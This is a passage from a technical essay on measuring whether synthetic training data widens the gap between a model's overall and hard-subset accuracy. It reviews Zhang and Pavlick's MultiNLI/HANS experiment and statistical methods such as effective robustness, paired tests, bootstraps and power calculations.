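Experiments with images also favour two-stage training, at least for overall scores. *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (2025) compared it with mixing, using four methods of making synthetic images and three amounts of real data. Two-stage training scored higher in 10 of the 12 combinations.

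The training run with the best overall performance may not have the smallest differences between groups. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) compares chest X-ray classifiers trained on about 66,000 real images, on up to 565,000 synthetic ones, on both together, and on synthetic images followed by real ones. It tests them on images from the hospital that supplied the real training data and on four outside collections.

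| Arm | AUC at the same hospital | Average change in AUC from real-only, all five test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.772 | – |
| Synthetic only | 0.756 | +2.1% |
| Mixed | 0.770 | +2.7% |
| Synthetic, then real | 0.798 | +6.5% |

Moroianu and colleagues also measured underdiagnosis, in which a model reports no finding for a patient who has one. For each arm, they calculated the difference between the highest and lowest underdiagnosis rates among patient groups. Two-stage training reduced this difference by an average of 19.3% compared with real data alone. But when they grouped patients by sex and age, the model trained only on synthetic images had the smallest differences, followed by the mixed model. An evaluator who kept only the arm with the best AUC would have missed this result.

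This experiment does not isolate the effect of training order. The two-stage model started from random weights, while the other three started from the weights of a model trained on ordinary photographs. The number of images used also differed greatly among the four models.

### How Zhang and Pavlick set up their experiment

Zhang and Pavlick used all four kinds of arm to test whether synthetic data reinforces the lexical overlap heuristic. Their task model and generator were both copies of Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023, and they fine-tuned each copy separately on MultiNLI.

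Zhang and Pavlick made six starting models by fine-tuning the task model on 0, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 100,000 or 391,722 real examples. The largest number is the whole MultiNLI training set except for 750 examples that they kept for validation. The model with no examples had not learned the task, because its classification head was randomly initialised. The head is a small added layer that turns the model's internal representation of a sentence pair into one of the three labels.

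Zhang and Pavlick trained the generator for one pass over the MultiNLI training set. The prompt gave the label first, and the generator wrote a premise and hypothesis to match, so they could request equal numbers of each label. The generator produced 1,819,813 usable examples. They discarded only outputs from which a program could not extract both sentences, and did not check whether the labels were correct.

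From this pool and from MultiNLI they drew three kinds of training set:

- Original sets contained real MultiNLI examples and served as the real-data control.
- Synthetic sets were random samples of the generator's output, with equal numbers of each label.
- Biased synthetic sets came from the same output, but every entailment example had lexical overlap and no other example did.

Each kind of data came in three sizes, which the paper gives as 18,020, 36,040 and 73,080 examples. The supply of suitable examples probably set the upper limit, since the generator had produced exactly 24,360 entailment examples with lexical overlap, a third of 73,080. Six starting models, three kinds of data and three sizes make 54 combinations.

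Zhang and Pavlick scored every model on MultiNLI's "matched" test set, whose sentences come from the same genres as the training data, and on all of HANS. They also scored every model on a hard subset containing only the HANS pairs with lexical overlap and a non-entailment label.

The third set is needed because an overall HANS score can hide near-total failure on the non-entailment half, where the heuristics give the wrong answer, as BERT's 52% average did. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) also uses accuracy on that half as the main measure of whether a model relies on these heuristics.

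### What they found

Synthetic data raised MultiNLI accuracy for the starting models that had been trained on little real data. When the synthetic set was large enough, the improvement was about as large as with real data. Neither kind of data made much difference for the starting models that already performed well on the task.

Zhang and Pavlick predicted that MultiNLI accuracy would rise while HANS accuracy fell, but this happened only for the model that started with 20,000 real examples. HANS accuracy also fell considerably for the model that started with all 391,722, but not monotonically. If synthetic data were gradually strengthening the heuristic, we would expect a steadier decline. Zhang and Pavlick call this result inconclusive.

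In most settings, real data improved HANS accuracy more than synthetic data did, or lowered it less. The biased arm did worst in almost all tests, and its accuracy on the hard subset fell towards zero. The subset could therefore detect a heuristic that training had strongly reinforced.

The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of scores. It reports no repeated seeds or error bars, so a reader cannot tell how much of any difference is due to chance. It also omits the task models' learning rates and number of epochs, so a reader cannot confirm that the arms received equal numbers of updates.

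### What follows from the experiment

The strong form of the hypothesis failed. Ordinary synthetic data improved a model's overall accuracy while lowering its accuracy on the blindspot from only one of six starting points, which is too few to show a regular pattern. With only one run reported per condition, even that case could be due to the random seed.

The six tests were not equally able to show the predicted pattern, however, because it requires a model that can still improve on MultiNLI and still get worse on HANS. The most thoroughly trained models had little room to improve on MultiNLI, and the model with a random head had not yet learned a heuristic that the new data could reinforce. The starting point of 20,000 examples may have shown the pattern because it lay between these extremes. If so, more starting points near it would be worth testing.

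The results supported a weaker form of the hypothesis. With enough examples, synthetic data was about as good as real data for overall accuracy, but it was usually worse for accuracy on HANS. The gap therefore tended to be wider after training on synthetic data than after training on the same amount of real data, even where both improved accuracy on HANS. The difference usually went the same way, which is some evidence that it is real. But the 54 combinations are not independent tests, because one generator produced all the synthetic examples and each starting model was used nine times.

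The real-data control also differed between starting points. The largest starting model had already trained on every real example in its control, so that arm could only repeat old data. If the researchers drew the control sets at random, the model that started with 100,000 examples would already have trained on about a quarter of its control set. At the small starting points, the synthetic arm had an advantage because the generator had trained on the full MultiNLI training set. Even a task model that had seen 5,000 real examples was therefore learning indirectly from nearly 400,000. The improvement on MultiNLI does not show that synthetic data would help as much if the generator had also seen only 5,000.

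Zhang and Pavlick infer from the biased arm that ordinary synthetic data does not over-represent the heuristic as much as they had expected. The comparison supports this only weakly, because every entailment example in the biased sets had lexical overlap, compared with about 4% of those in the generator's full output. A moderate bias could still do moderate harm. A biased arm with overlap in 10% or 20% of its entailment examples would have shown whether HANS could detect such a bias.

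They also conclude that reinforcement of bias would "probably not cause significant issues" when developers use unfiltered synthetic data. One experiment on one task can't support so broad a conclusion, and they are more cautious in their list of limitations. There they note that other biases may behave differently, that training the language model together with a random head may have affected the results, and that many developers mix real and synthetic data instead of using them in sequence.

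Zhang and Pavlick trained the task models on real data first and synthetic data last, the reverse of the usual two-stage method. In Li and Zou's linear setting, a long final stage on synthetic data would move the model all the way to the synthetic rule. A developer who finished with real data instead might therefore see a smaller disadvantage on HANS than Zhang and Pavlick did, or none.

The experiment appeared in May 2025 at a workshop on negative results in language processing, and the code is public. It seems not to have been directly replicated by late 2026. Related work gives reason to expect different results with other models. In experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues, the Qwen model improved at reasoning, mathematics and programming using its own text, but a small Llama model given the same treatment improved only on some multiple-choice tests of knowledge and comprehension. Text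 from the Qwen model did not help the Llama model more than the Llama model's own text did, so the quality of the Qwen text alone does not explain the difference.

How the synthetic data is generated may also matter. Zhang and Pavlick's generator imitated MultiNLI, including its shortage of counterexamples. According to *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025), Hosseini and colleagues instead prompted language models to write accurately labeled inference examples across many subject areas, and models trained on these examples did better on unfamiliar subjects. HANS tests a different kind of difficulty, since a model can do well on new subjects and still predict entailment from word overlap.

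A follow-up could use the design of Lago and colleagues, who generated data with six models from four families and four styles of prompt, then compared how well several task models learned from it. Adding HANS would show whether the disadvantage that Zhang and Pavlick found applies to synthetic data in general or only to data from one Llama-2 model imitating MultiNLI.

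## Deciding what counts as closing or widening

After the arms have taken both tests, an evaluator can calculate each model's gap from its overall accuracy *A* and its hard-subset accuracy *H*:

*G* = *A* − *H*

A developer who wants to know whether training on synthetic data closed the gap compares the trained model with the starting model. To find out whether synthetic data left a larger gap than real data would have, an evaluator subtracts the change in the real-data control from the change in the synthetic arm:

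[*G*(synthetic) − *G*(start)] − [*G*(real) − *G*(start)] = *G*(synthetic) − *G*(real)

The starting model's gap cancels out if both arms began from the same model, so an error in measuring it cannot affect the answer.

These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the gap is 40 points in the starting model, 35 after training on synthetic data and 28 after training on real data. Synthetic data closes the gap by 5 points but leaves it 7 points wider than real data does. The gap can also widen while both scores rise, if overall accuracy rises more. A widening gap alone would therefore not confirm Zhang and Pavlick's hypothesis, because they expected hard-subset accuracy to fall.

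If the hard subset is a slice of the general test set, *A* already includes it. With *w* as the slice's share of the test and *E* as accuracy on everything else, the gap becomes

*G* = (1 − *w*)(*E* − *H*)

*G* and *E* − *H* are nearly equal when the slice is 2% of the test. But if the slice is 40% of the test, a 30-point difference between the slice and the rest gives a *G* of only 18 points, so it is better to compare *H* with *E* directly.

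### Points, error ratios and log-odds

The same scores can show a closing gap on one scale and a widening gap on another. In this invented example, both accuracies rise:

| Measure | Before | After | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 90% | – |
| Hard-subset accuracy | 40% | 55% | – |
| Difference in points | 40 | 35 | Closed |
| Ratio of error rates | 60 / 20 = 3 | 45 / 10 = 4.5 | Widened |
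| Difference in log-odds | 1.79 | 2.00 | Widened |

The log-odds of an accuracy *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and range from minus infinity at 0% to plus infinity at 100%. The scales disagree because the hard subset gained more percentage points (15, compared with 10 overall), but training removed a smaller share of its errors (a quarter, compared with half overall).

Measuring the gap in percentage points suits decisions in which every mistake does about the same harm, because it counts how many more mistakes the model makes on 100 hard cases than on 100 typical ones. The ratio of error rates suits questions of fairness, because it measures how many times more likely a person with a hard case is to get a wrong answer than a typical person. But the ratio becomes unstable when overall accuracy is very high. If overall accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% while accuracy on the hard subset stays at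 90%, the ratio doubles from 10 to 20.

Log-odds are useful for comparing models at very different levels of accuracy. Rises from 94% to 99% and from 50% to 55% are both 5 points, but the first removes five-sixths of the errors and the second removes a tenth. In log-odds, the rises are 1.84 and 0.20. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, which is a problem with HANS, where BERT scored 0% on some templates.

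Before seeing any results, an evaluator should choose the main scale and the smallest change that would matter in practice. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) similarly advise researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents to set an acceptable discrepancy before comparing the model's answers with people's. If another scale leads to the opposite conclusion, the evaluator should report that too.

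The choice of performance measure matters as much as the scale. Moroianu and colleagues tested their chest X-ray classifiers on PadChest, a dataset from an outside hospital, and divided the patients into eight groups by sex and age. Two-stage training raised the AUC of all eight groups above that of the real-only model, but the gap between the best and worst groups grew from 0.295 to 0.315 because the best group gained more. For the same models and patients, the gap in underdiagnosis rates shrank from 0.603 to 0.490. The wider AUC gap may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap, but the change in the underdiagnosis gap is well outside its confidence intervals.

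### Splitting a narrowing into two parts

A gap can close because the hard subset improved or because overall accuracy fell. With 0 for the starting model and 1 for the trained one, the narrowing is the sum of the two parts:

*G*₀ − *G*₁ = (*H*₁ − *H*₀) + (*A*₀ − *A*₁)

The three trained models in this invented example all close the gap by 10 points:

| Model | *A* | *H* | Gap | Part from *H* rising | Part from *A* falling |
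|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | 50% | 30 | – | – |
| Trained model P | 80% | 60% | 20 | +10 | 0 |
| Trained model Q | 70% | 50% | 20 | 0 | +10 |
| Trained model R | 62% | 42% | 20 | −8 | +18 |

Only model P is an improvement. Model R is worse than the starting model on both tests, but someone who saw only the gap could not tell it from P.

This happens in real experiments. Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, on an equal number of synthetic images, or on both. They then tested the classifiers on ImageNet's own validation photographs and on sketches of the same kinds of object. For one of their classifiers, the results were:

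| Training data | Photographs | Sketches | Gap | Part from sketches | Part from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 78.4% | 25.0% | 53.4 | – | – |
| Synthetic | 32.4% | 21.6% | 10.8 | −3.4 | +46.0 |
| Both | 78.4% | 40.1% | 38.3 | +15.1 | 0 |

The model trained only on synthetic images has by far the smallest gap, but that is because it became so bad at recognising photographs. Its ratio of error rates also fell, from 3.5 to 1.2, so measuring the gap as a ratio does not reveal the problem either. The mixed model has a larger gap but is much more useful. Evaluators should therefore always report *A* and *H* alongside any gap.

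### Effective robustness

Models that do better overall usually do better on hard cases too, so a model's hard-subset accuracy may have risen only as much as its gain in overall accuracy would predict. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two models. The first scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a harder one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the harder test, but it loses 14 points between the tests, while the first loses only 5.

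They proposed a measure called effective robustness, which an evaluator calculates in three steps:

1. Score many ordinary models on both tests.
2. Convert the scores to log-odds and fit a straight line through them. The line gives β(*A*), the hard-subset accuracy to expect from an ordinary model whose overall accuracy is *A*.
3. Subtract this expected accuracy from the new model's actual accuracy on the hard subset.

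In symbols, with *a* and *b* as the slope and intercept of the line:

log-odds of β(*A*) = *a* × (log-odds of *A*) + *b*

Effective robustness = *H* − β(*A*)

A positive value means that the model does better on the hard subset than its overall accuracy predicts. The model in the earlier example went from 80% overall and 40% on the hard subset to 90% and 55%. If the line passes through the starting scores with a slope of 0.75, it predicts 55% on the hard subset for a model that scores 90% overall, so the effective robustness is zero. An ordinary improvement would have produced both the smaller gap in points and the larger gap in log-odds. With a slope of 1, the line would predict 60%, and the model would fall 5 points short. A difference in log-odds in effect assumes a slope of 1, while effective robustness estimates the slope from data.

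The original evidence for such lines came from images. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and fitted the line to the 78 with standard training. On ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected by ImageNet's original procedure, the line explained almost all the variation between models (*r*² rounded to 1.00). *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this to more than 3,000 models and several other kinds of image, including satellite pictures. In many cases, changing a model's size, training length or amount of training data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

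Where such a line holds, the real-data control should have effective robustness near zero, because more real data of the same kind only moves the model along the line. If the synthetic arm lands below the line, lower overall accuracy does not fully explain its low hard-subset score. An evaluator can draw the line by training the task model on different amounts of real data. Zhang and Pavlick's starting models differed in just this way and could supply some of the points.

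A model with high effective robustness can still perform poorly, so Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in *H* from the model without the intervention. They found that the two measures can conflict in models trained on images that an algorithm had altered to fool them. On a test that takes the model's worst answer among neighbouring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for one common model design, this training lowered accuracy on the test by an average of 8.5 points.

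Bansal and Grover's results show how extending the line too far can produce an impossible prediction. Averaged over five types of classifier, effective robustness on sketches was 37.8 points for training on synthetic images alone and 14.9 for the mixture. Yet the synthetic-only classifier in the table above recognised just 21.6% of the sketches. A score that low can be 37.8 points above the prediction only if the predicted accuracy is negative. The researchers had fitted the line to classifiers trained on real images, which scored far higher on photographs than the synthetic-only ones. A fit in log-odds would keep the prediction between 0% and 100%, but it would still be a guess outside the range of the models used to fit it.

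### Where the relation breaks down or reverses

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Models with about 95% accuracy on breast tissue images from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital, so a line can't usefully predict accuracy there. On wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) likewise fits separate lines for models trained on ImageNet and models trained on a collection of captioned photographs. The models used to fit the line should therefore have the same pretraining as the task model.

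A linear relation between accuracies that holds for a whole test set may not hold for subsets of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 chest X-ray classifiers on four collections of images and tested them on a fifth collection. Across models, accuracy on the training collections and accuracy on the new one had a correlation of 0.86. They then used an algorithm to search for the images on which this relation was weakest or reversed. It found 55,000 images, about 77% of the new collection, where the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the training collections tended to do worse on these images.

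Salaudeen and colleagues measured the reversed correlation on models that the search had not used. Random selections of images kept the positive correlation, so the reversal is not just a product of taking a smaller sample. But they designed the search to find reversals, so we cannot infer from the result how often a subset chosen for other reasons would show one. It is also unclear what the selected images have in common. For example, one category of pleural disease was only slightly more common among them than in the whole collection (68% against 61%).

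The method of choosing the hard subset also affects how overall accuracy relates to accuracy on that subset. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in the relation on ImageNet-A, a set of images that the model ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rose steeply among the better models, so a single straight line would fit both groups poorly. A line fitted to one kind of difficulty also may not hold for another. *OODBench* (2026) compared how much the accuracy of vision-language models, which process both images and text, dropped on hard examples and on examples unlike their training data. Models with a large drop on one kind did not necessarily have a large drop on the other.

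Wrong training labels are another cause, and they are important here because generators often mislabel examples. In experiments in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), a misleading feature, such as the colour of a handwritten digit, was correlated with the label. Models that were more accurate on the training distribution were also more accurate on a test where the correlation was weaker when few labels were wrong, but less accurate on it when many were. In a similar experiment on satellite images, the relation between the two accuracies stayed positive if training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

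Reversals can also occur between runs of a single experiment. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports them across models that differed in training epochs and seed. An evaluator should plot the control runs on the chosen hard subset before relying on effective robustness. If the runs do not form a line, comparing *A* and *H* between arms is still valid.

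### Chance levels

Random guessing scores about 33% on MultiNLI's three labels and 50% on HANS's two, which makes the raw gap between them look too small. A common correction rescales each score so that chance becomes 0% and a perfect score stays at 100%:

Corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (100% − chance)

BERT's average scores of 84% on MultiNLI and 52% on HANS become 76% and 4%, and the gap grows from 32 points to 72.

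The correction does not work for a hard subset in which every item has the same label. In the HANS pairs where the heuristics fail, two of the three MultiNLI labels count as correct. A model that picks evenly among the three scores about 67% on these pairs and 33% on MultiNLI, a gap of −33 points. A model that always gives the same label scores 0% or 100% on the pairs, depending on the label. Zhang and Pavlick's starting model with no MultiNLI training could have scored anywhere from 0% to 100% on them, so a change in its gap is weak evidence about the heuristic.

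A shift in how often a model answers "entailment" can also close the gap. BERT gave that answer for roughly 97% of the HANS pairs where "entailment" is correct and 93% of those where it is wrong, which form the hard subset. Suppose more training changes these rates to 77% and 73%. Accuracy on the hard subset rises from 7% to 27%, so the gap closes by 20 points if overall accuracy is unchanged. But the model is no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, because the rates still differ by 4 points and the average HANS score is still 52%.

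The evaluator can see this shift by comparing scores on the two halves of HANS. For a fairer comparison with MultiNLI, the evaluator can merge "neutral" and "contradiction" in MultiNLI too, then average the accuracy on entailment and non-entailment pairs. Random guessing and always giving the same answer then both score 50% on either test. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) similarly handles unequal class sizes with macro F1, which gives every class equal weight.

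The rule for merging labels must also be the same in every arm. McCoy and colleagues took the model's most probable label and converted it to "non-entailment" if it was "neutral" or "contradiction". They could instead have added the probabilities of those two labels. If a model gives "entailment" 40% and the other labels 30% each, the first rule results in "entailment" and the second in "non-entailment". In their experiment the choice made little difference, because the models almost always gave one label more than half of the probability.

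### Ceilings

Part of a gap may be impossible to remove. In the earlier example of a test with wrong labels, even a perfect model would score 98% overall and 82% on the hard subset, a gap of 16 points.

Human scores can help estimate the ceiling, but the estimate depends on who takes the test. Crowdworkers scored 92% on MultiNLI and 76% on HANS, a gap of 16 points. If their scores were the ceiling, half of BERT's 32-point gap would reflect the difficulty of the sentences. But three linguists who had never seen HANS averaged 97% on it, so the crowdworkers' score is not the limit.

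The gap can close just because overall accuracy is near its ceiling, since any improvement on the hard subset then reduces the difference in points. If the starting model is already near that ceiling, the real-data control will show the same effect, which is another reason to compare the arms with each other.

### Worst-group accuracy

When a dataset has several predefined groups, researchers often use worst-group accuracy in place of *H*. It is useful because no group scores below it, but it can refer to a different group in each model. Suppose a bird detector scores 60% on empty skies and 65% on birds in forests. After training on synthetic images, it scores 75% and 62%. Worst-group accuracy has risen from 60% to 62%, which does not show the 15-point gain on skies or the 3-point drop in forests.

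Averaging worst-group accuracy over seeds can also be misleading. If one run scores 60% on skies and 80% on forests, and another scores the reverse, the average worst-group accuracy is 60%, even though each group averages 70%. A low average worst-group accuracy can mean that one group always does badly or that a different group does badly each time, and these problems need different remedies.

Part of the worst group's low score is due to chance, as with the worst of many clusters. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten groups, and each group has 100 test examples. The lowest measured score will be about 74% on average, which looks like a gap of 6 points where none exists. With 1,000 examples per group, it will be about 78%. Worst-group scores from tests with different numbers or sizes of groups are therefore not comparable.

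An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by finding the starting model's worst group on the validation half of the data, then measuring that group's accuracy on the test half in every arm. A table of all the groups' scores will show whether another group has become the worst.

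## Telling a real change from noise

A model trained on real data and one trained on synthetic data will show somewhat different gaps between overall and hard-subset accuracy even if the two datasets are equally good. Part of the difference comes from the random seeds of the two runs, which can change accuracy much more on a hard subset than on a general test set.

In 2019, McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the classification head. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. BERT's 0% on these swaps in the original HANS experiment was therefore just one result from a wide range. Across all the pairs in HANS's lexical overlap category where the heuristic fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Zhang and Pavlick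 used single runs on a hard subset of this kind.

Larger models have the same problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, using reasoning examples that were 98.5% synthetic. They ran one configuration three times and changed only the seed:

| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested format |
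|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The overall range of 7.7 points was larger than any measured effect of data or training recipe. The range on logic was almost three times as large, although some of the second run's errors were probably formatting errors, not reasoning errors. A new seed can also change which label a model tends to give. In one case, the share of true statements that the model labelled true fell from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead.

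How much the random seed changes a score depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances over five seeds that correspond to standard deviations of 0.3 points on QQP, a large set of question pairs, and 4.3 points on RTE, a small inference dataset. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model scored from 0.73 to 0.82 on a measure of harmfulness, depending on the seed.

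### Why some hard subsets are so unstable

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain why some test sets vary more than others. Let *Cᵢ* be 1 if a model answers item *i* correctly and 0 if it does not. Over many seeds, the variance of accuracy on *n* items is

Var(accuracy) = (1/*n*²) × [Σ Var(*Cᵢ*) + 2 Σ Cov(*Cᵢ*, *Cⱼ*)]

where the second sum covers every pair of different items. The first sum measures how unstable the single answers are. The second measures how far answers change together. If a new seed flips one answer and a thousand similar answers flip with it, accuracy moves a long way.

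Zhou and colleagues trained BERT with ten seeds and calculated both parts. The last column shows how much accuracy would have varied, in percentage points, if the answers had changed independently.

| Test set | Standard deviation across seeds | With independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| SNLI-hard | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| Numerical stress test | 3.76 | 0.33 |

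On HANS, the instability of single answers accounts for less than 1% of the variance, and covariance accounts for the rest. The numerical stress test, a set of inference items about quantities, shows the same pattern. Because scores on small test sets vary more, Zhou and colleagues also adjusted the standard deviations for the number of items. For one large RoBERTa model, the adjusted standard deviation on the numerical test was 27 times that on MultiNLI.

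They trace the covariance to templates, which produce many items with the same grammar and vocabulary. SNLI-hard is much more stable because people wrote its sentences freely. EQUATE, an inference dataset about quantities, allows a closer comparison because it has a natural part and a synthetic part. BERT's adjusted standard deviation was about the same on the natural part as on MultiNLI, but 13 times as large on the synthetic part.

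A simple formula gives a sense of the loss of information. Suppose each template has *m* items, and correctness on any two items from the same template has correlation *r*. The variance of accuracy is then larger than for independent items by a factor called the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

HANS has 30 templates of 1,000 items. If *r*, the correlation between results on items from the same template, is 0.1, the design effect is about 101, and the 30,000 items provide about as much information as 300 independent ones. Keeping only 100 items per template would still provide the equivalent of 275. Adding new templates therefore helps far more than adding items to existing ones.

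Ordinary benchmarks can have this problem too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, was 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for shared passages. The variance was therefore about 9 times larger (a ratio called the design effect), so the questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

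### Scoring both models on the same items

An evaluator can reduce the noise from test items by giving both models the same items and counting the flips, the items that only one of them gets right. Let *b* be the number that only the second model gets right and *c* the number that only the first gets right. The difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

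If two models each score about 40% on a hard subset of 500 items, and exactly one model is right on 10% of the items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.4 points. Testing the models on two separate samples of 500 items would raise it to about 3.1 points. The paired comparison is more precise because the items that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out.

McNemar's test uses the same counts. If the models are equally good, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and the test statistic (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. With 33 flips in favour of the second model and 17 against, accuracy rises by 3.2 points and the statistic is 5.1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the models had been tested on separate samples, the same rise would be about one standard error, which is very weak evidence.

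The number of flips depends on how similar the models are. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's own score. In the example above, that would be 2.2 points. Two arms that start from the same model will often agree more than a typical pair.

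Wang also measured the noise from a language model giving different answers to the same question. On HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, two typical models that each solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. A paired test lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

McNemar's test treats the flips as independent. If most of the 33 favourable flips came from a single template, the result would be the same, but it would be poor evidence about the other templates. A clustered bootstrap allows for this:

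1. Draw templates at random with replacement until there are as many as in the hard subset. Some templates will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all the items from each drawn template and calculate the difference between the two models.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to paraphrases by resampling whole questions. A bootstrap over few clusters tends to give an interval that is too narrow. HANS has only 15 templates where the heuristics fail, so the evaluator should also report the result for each template. Resampling templates is right for a claim about word overlap in general, but the evaluator can resample items within each template if the claim is only about those 15 constructions.

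These tests compare two trained models, not the datasets behind them. A paired test would find a highly significant difference between the best and worst BERT runs on the subject-object swaps, even though both trained on the same data. Wang ran paired tests on models that differed only in training seed. The tests found significant differences more often than chance would predict on NQ, a question-answering benchmark, and less often on HellaSwag. An evaluator therefore needs several training runs per dataset to draw a conclusion about the data.

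### An interval for the difference between two gaps

With one run per arm, the difference between the gaps is the difference in overall accuracy minus the difference in hard-subset accuracy. If the general test set and the hard subset share no items, the squared standard errors of these two differences add. Suppose 8% of 10,000 general items flip, which gives a standard error of 0.28 points, and the standard error for the hard subset is 1.41 points, as in the earlier example. The standard error of the difference between the gaps is then √(0.28² + 1.41²), or 1.44 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the hard subset, so a larger general test would barely reduce it. If the hard subset is a slice of the general test, the evaluator should resample the whole test, so that each shared item affects both *A* and *H*.

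With several runs per arm, the interval must also include the variation between runs. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method for this called the Multi-Bootstrap. It draws both the runs and the test items at random with replacement, calculates the average score over the drawn runs and items, and repeats. To compare two arms, an evaluator would calculate each arm's gap in every repetition and subtract one from the other.

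The best design uses several copies of the starting model, each made with a different seed. The evaluator trains each copy once on real data and once on synthetic data, and the bootstrap resamples the two resulting models as a pair. Differences between copies that affect both arms cancel out, as differences in item difficulty do in a paired test. If the two arms start from different copies, the bootstrap resamples their runs separately, which usually gives a wider interval.

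### Which parts of the experiment to repeat

Four parts of an experiment on synthetic data involve chance:

| Source of randomness | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|
| Training of the generator | Train the generator again with a new seed |
| Choice of synthetic examples | Draw a new set from the same generator |
| Training of the task model | Train again on the same set with a new seed |
| Choice of test items | Resample the items or templates, with no new training |

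Repeating only the third is cheapest, but it cannot show whether another synthetic set would have given the same result. Suppose an evaluator trains *g* generators, draws *s* sets from each and trains *t* task models on each set. Apart from the noise from test items, the variance of the arm's average score is

σ²(generator)/*g* + σ²(set)/(*gs*) + σ²(seed)/(*gst*)

If the standard deviation is 2 points between generators, 1 between sets and 4 between seeds, the average of 16 task models trained on one set has a standard deviation of 2.4 points. More runs on that set could not bring it below 2.2. Training four task models on each of four sets, with each set from a different generator, also takes 16 models but lowers the standard deviation to 1.5.

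Few experiments repeat every part. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, trained each of three kinds of chest X-ray generator three times to compare image quality. To compare the images as training data, they trained four classifiers on each synthetic set. Classifiers trained on images from their new generator had an AUC 0.011 higher than those trained on images from an older one, with a 95% interval of 0.007 to 0.016. This interval includes variation between classifier seeds but not between training runs of the generators, so a retrained generator might give a difference outside it.

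The same work shows that a small test group can mislead. A classifier's AUC for Asian women aged 60 to 80 was 0.88 (interval 0.82 to 0.93) on 51 real images, but 0.78 on a separate set of 211.

### How many seeds and items

The number of runs needed in each arm depends on σ, the standard deviation between runs, and Δ, the smallest change that the evaluator wants to detect:

Runs per arm = 2 × [(1.96 + *z*) × σ/Δ]²

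The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%. The experiment's power is its chance of detecting a real change of size Δ. For 80% power, *z* is 0.84, and for 90% power, it is 1.28.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this formula with 90% power and their σ of 4.4 points. They would have needed about 11 runs per arm to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources for either. Three runs also give a poor estimate of σ, and the 95% interval for theirs was 2.3 to 27.7 points. Over that interval, the runs needed per arm to detect the larger effect range from 3 to about 400.

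With the standard deviations that Zhou and colleagues found for BERT, the smallest change that an experiment would detect with 80% power is:

| Test set | 5 runs per arm | 10 runs per arm | 20 runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.4 points | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |
| HANS | 2.7 points | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Numerical stress test | 6.7 points | 4.7 points | 3.3 points |

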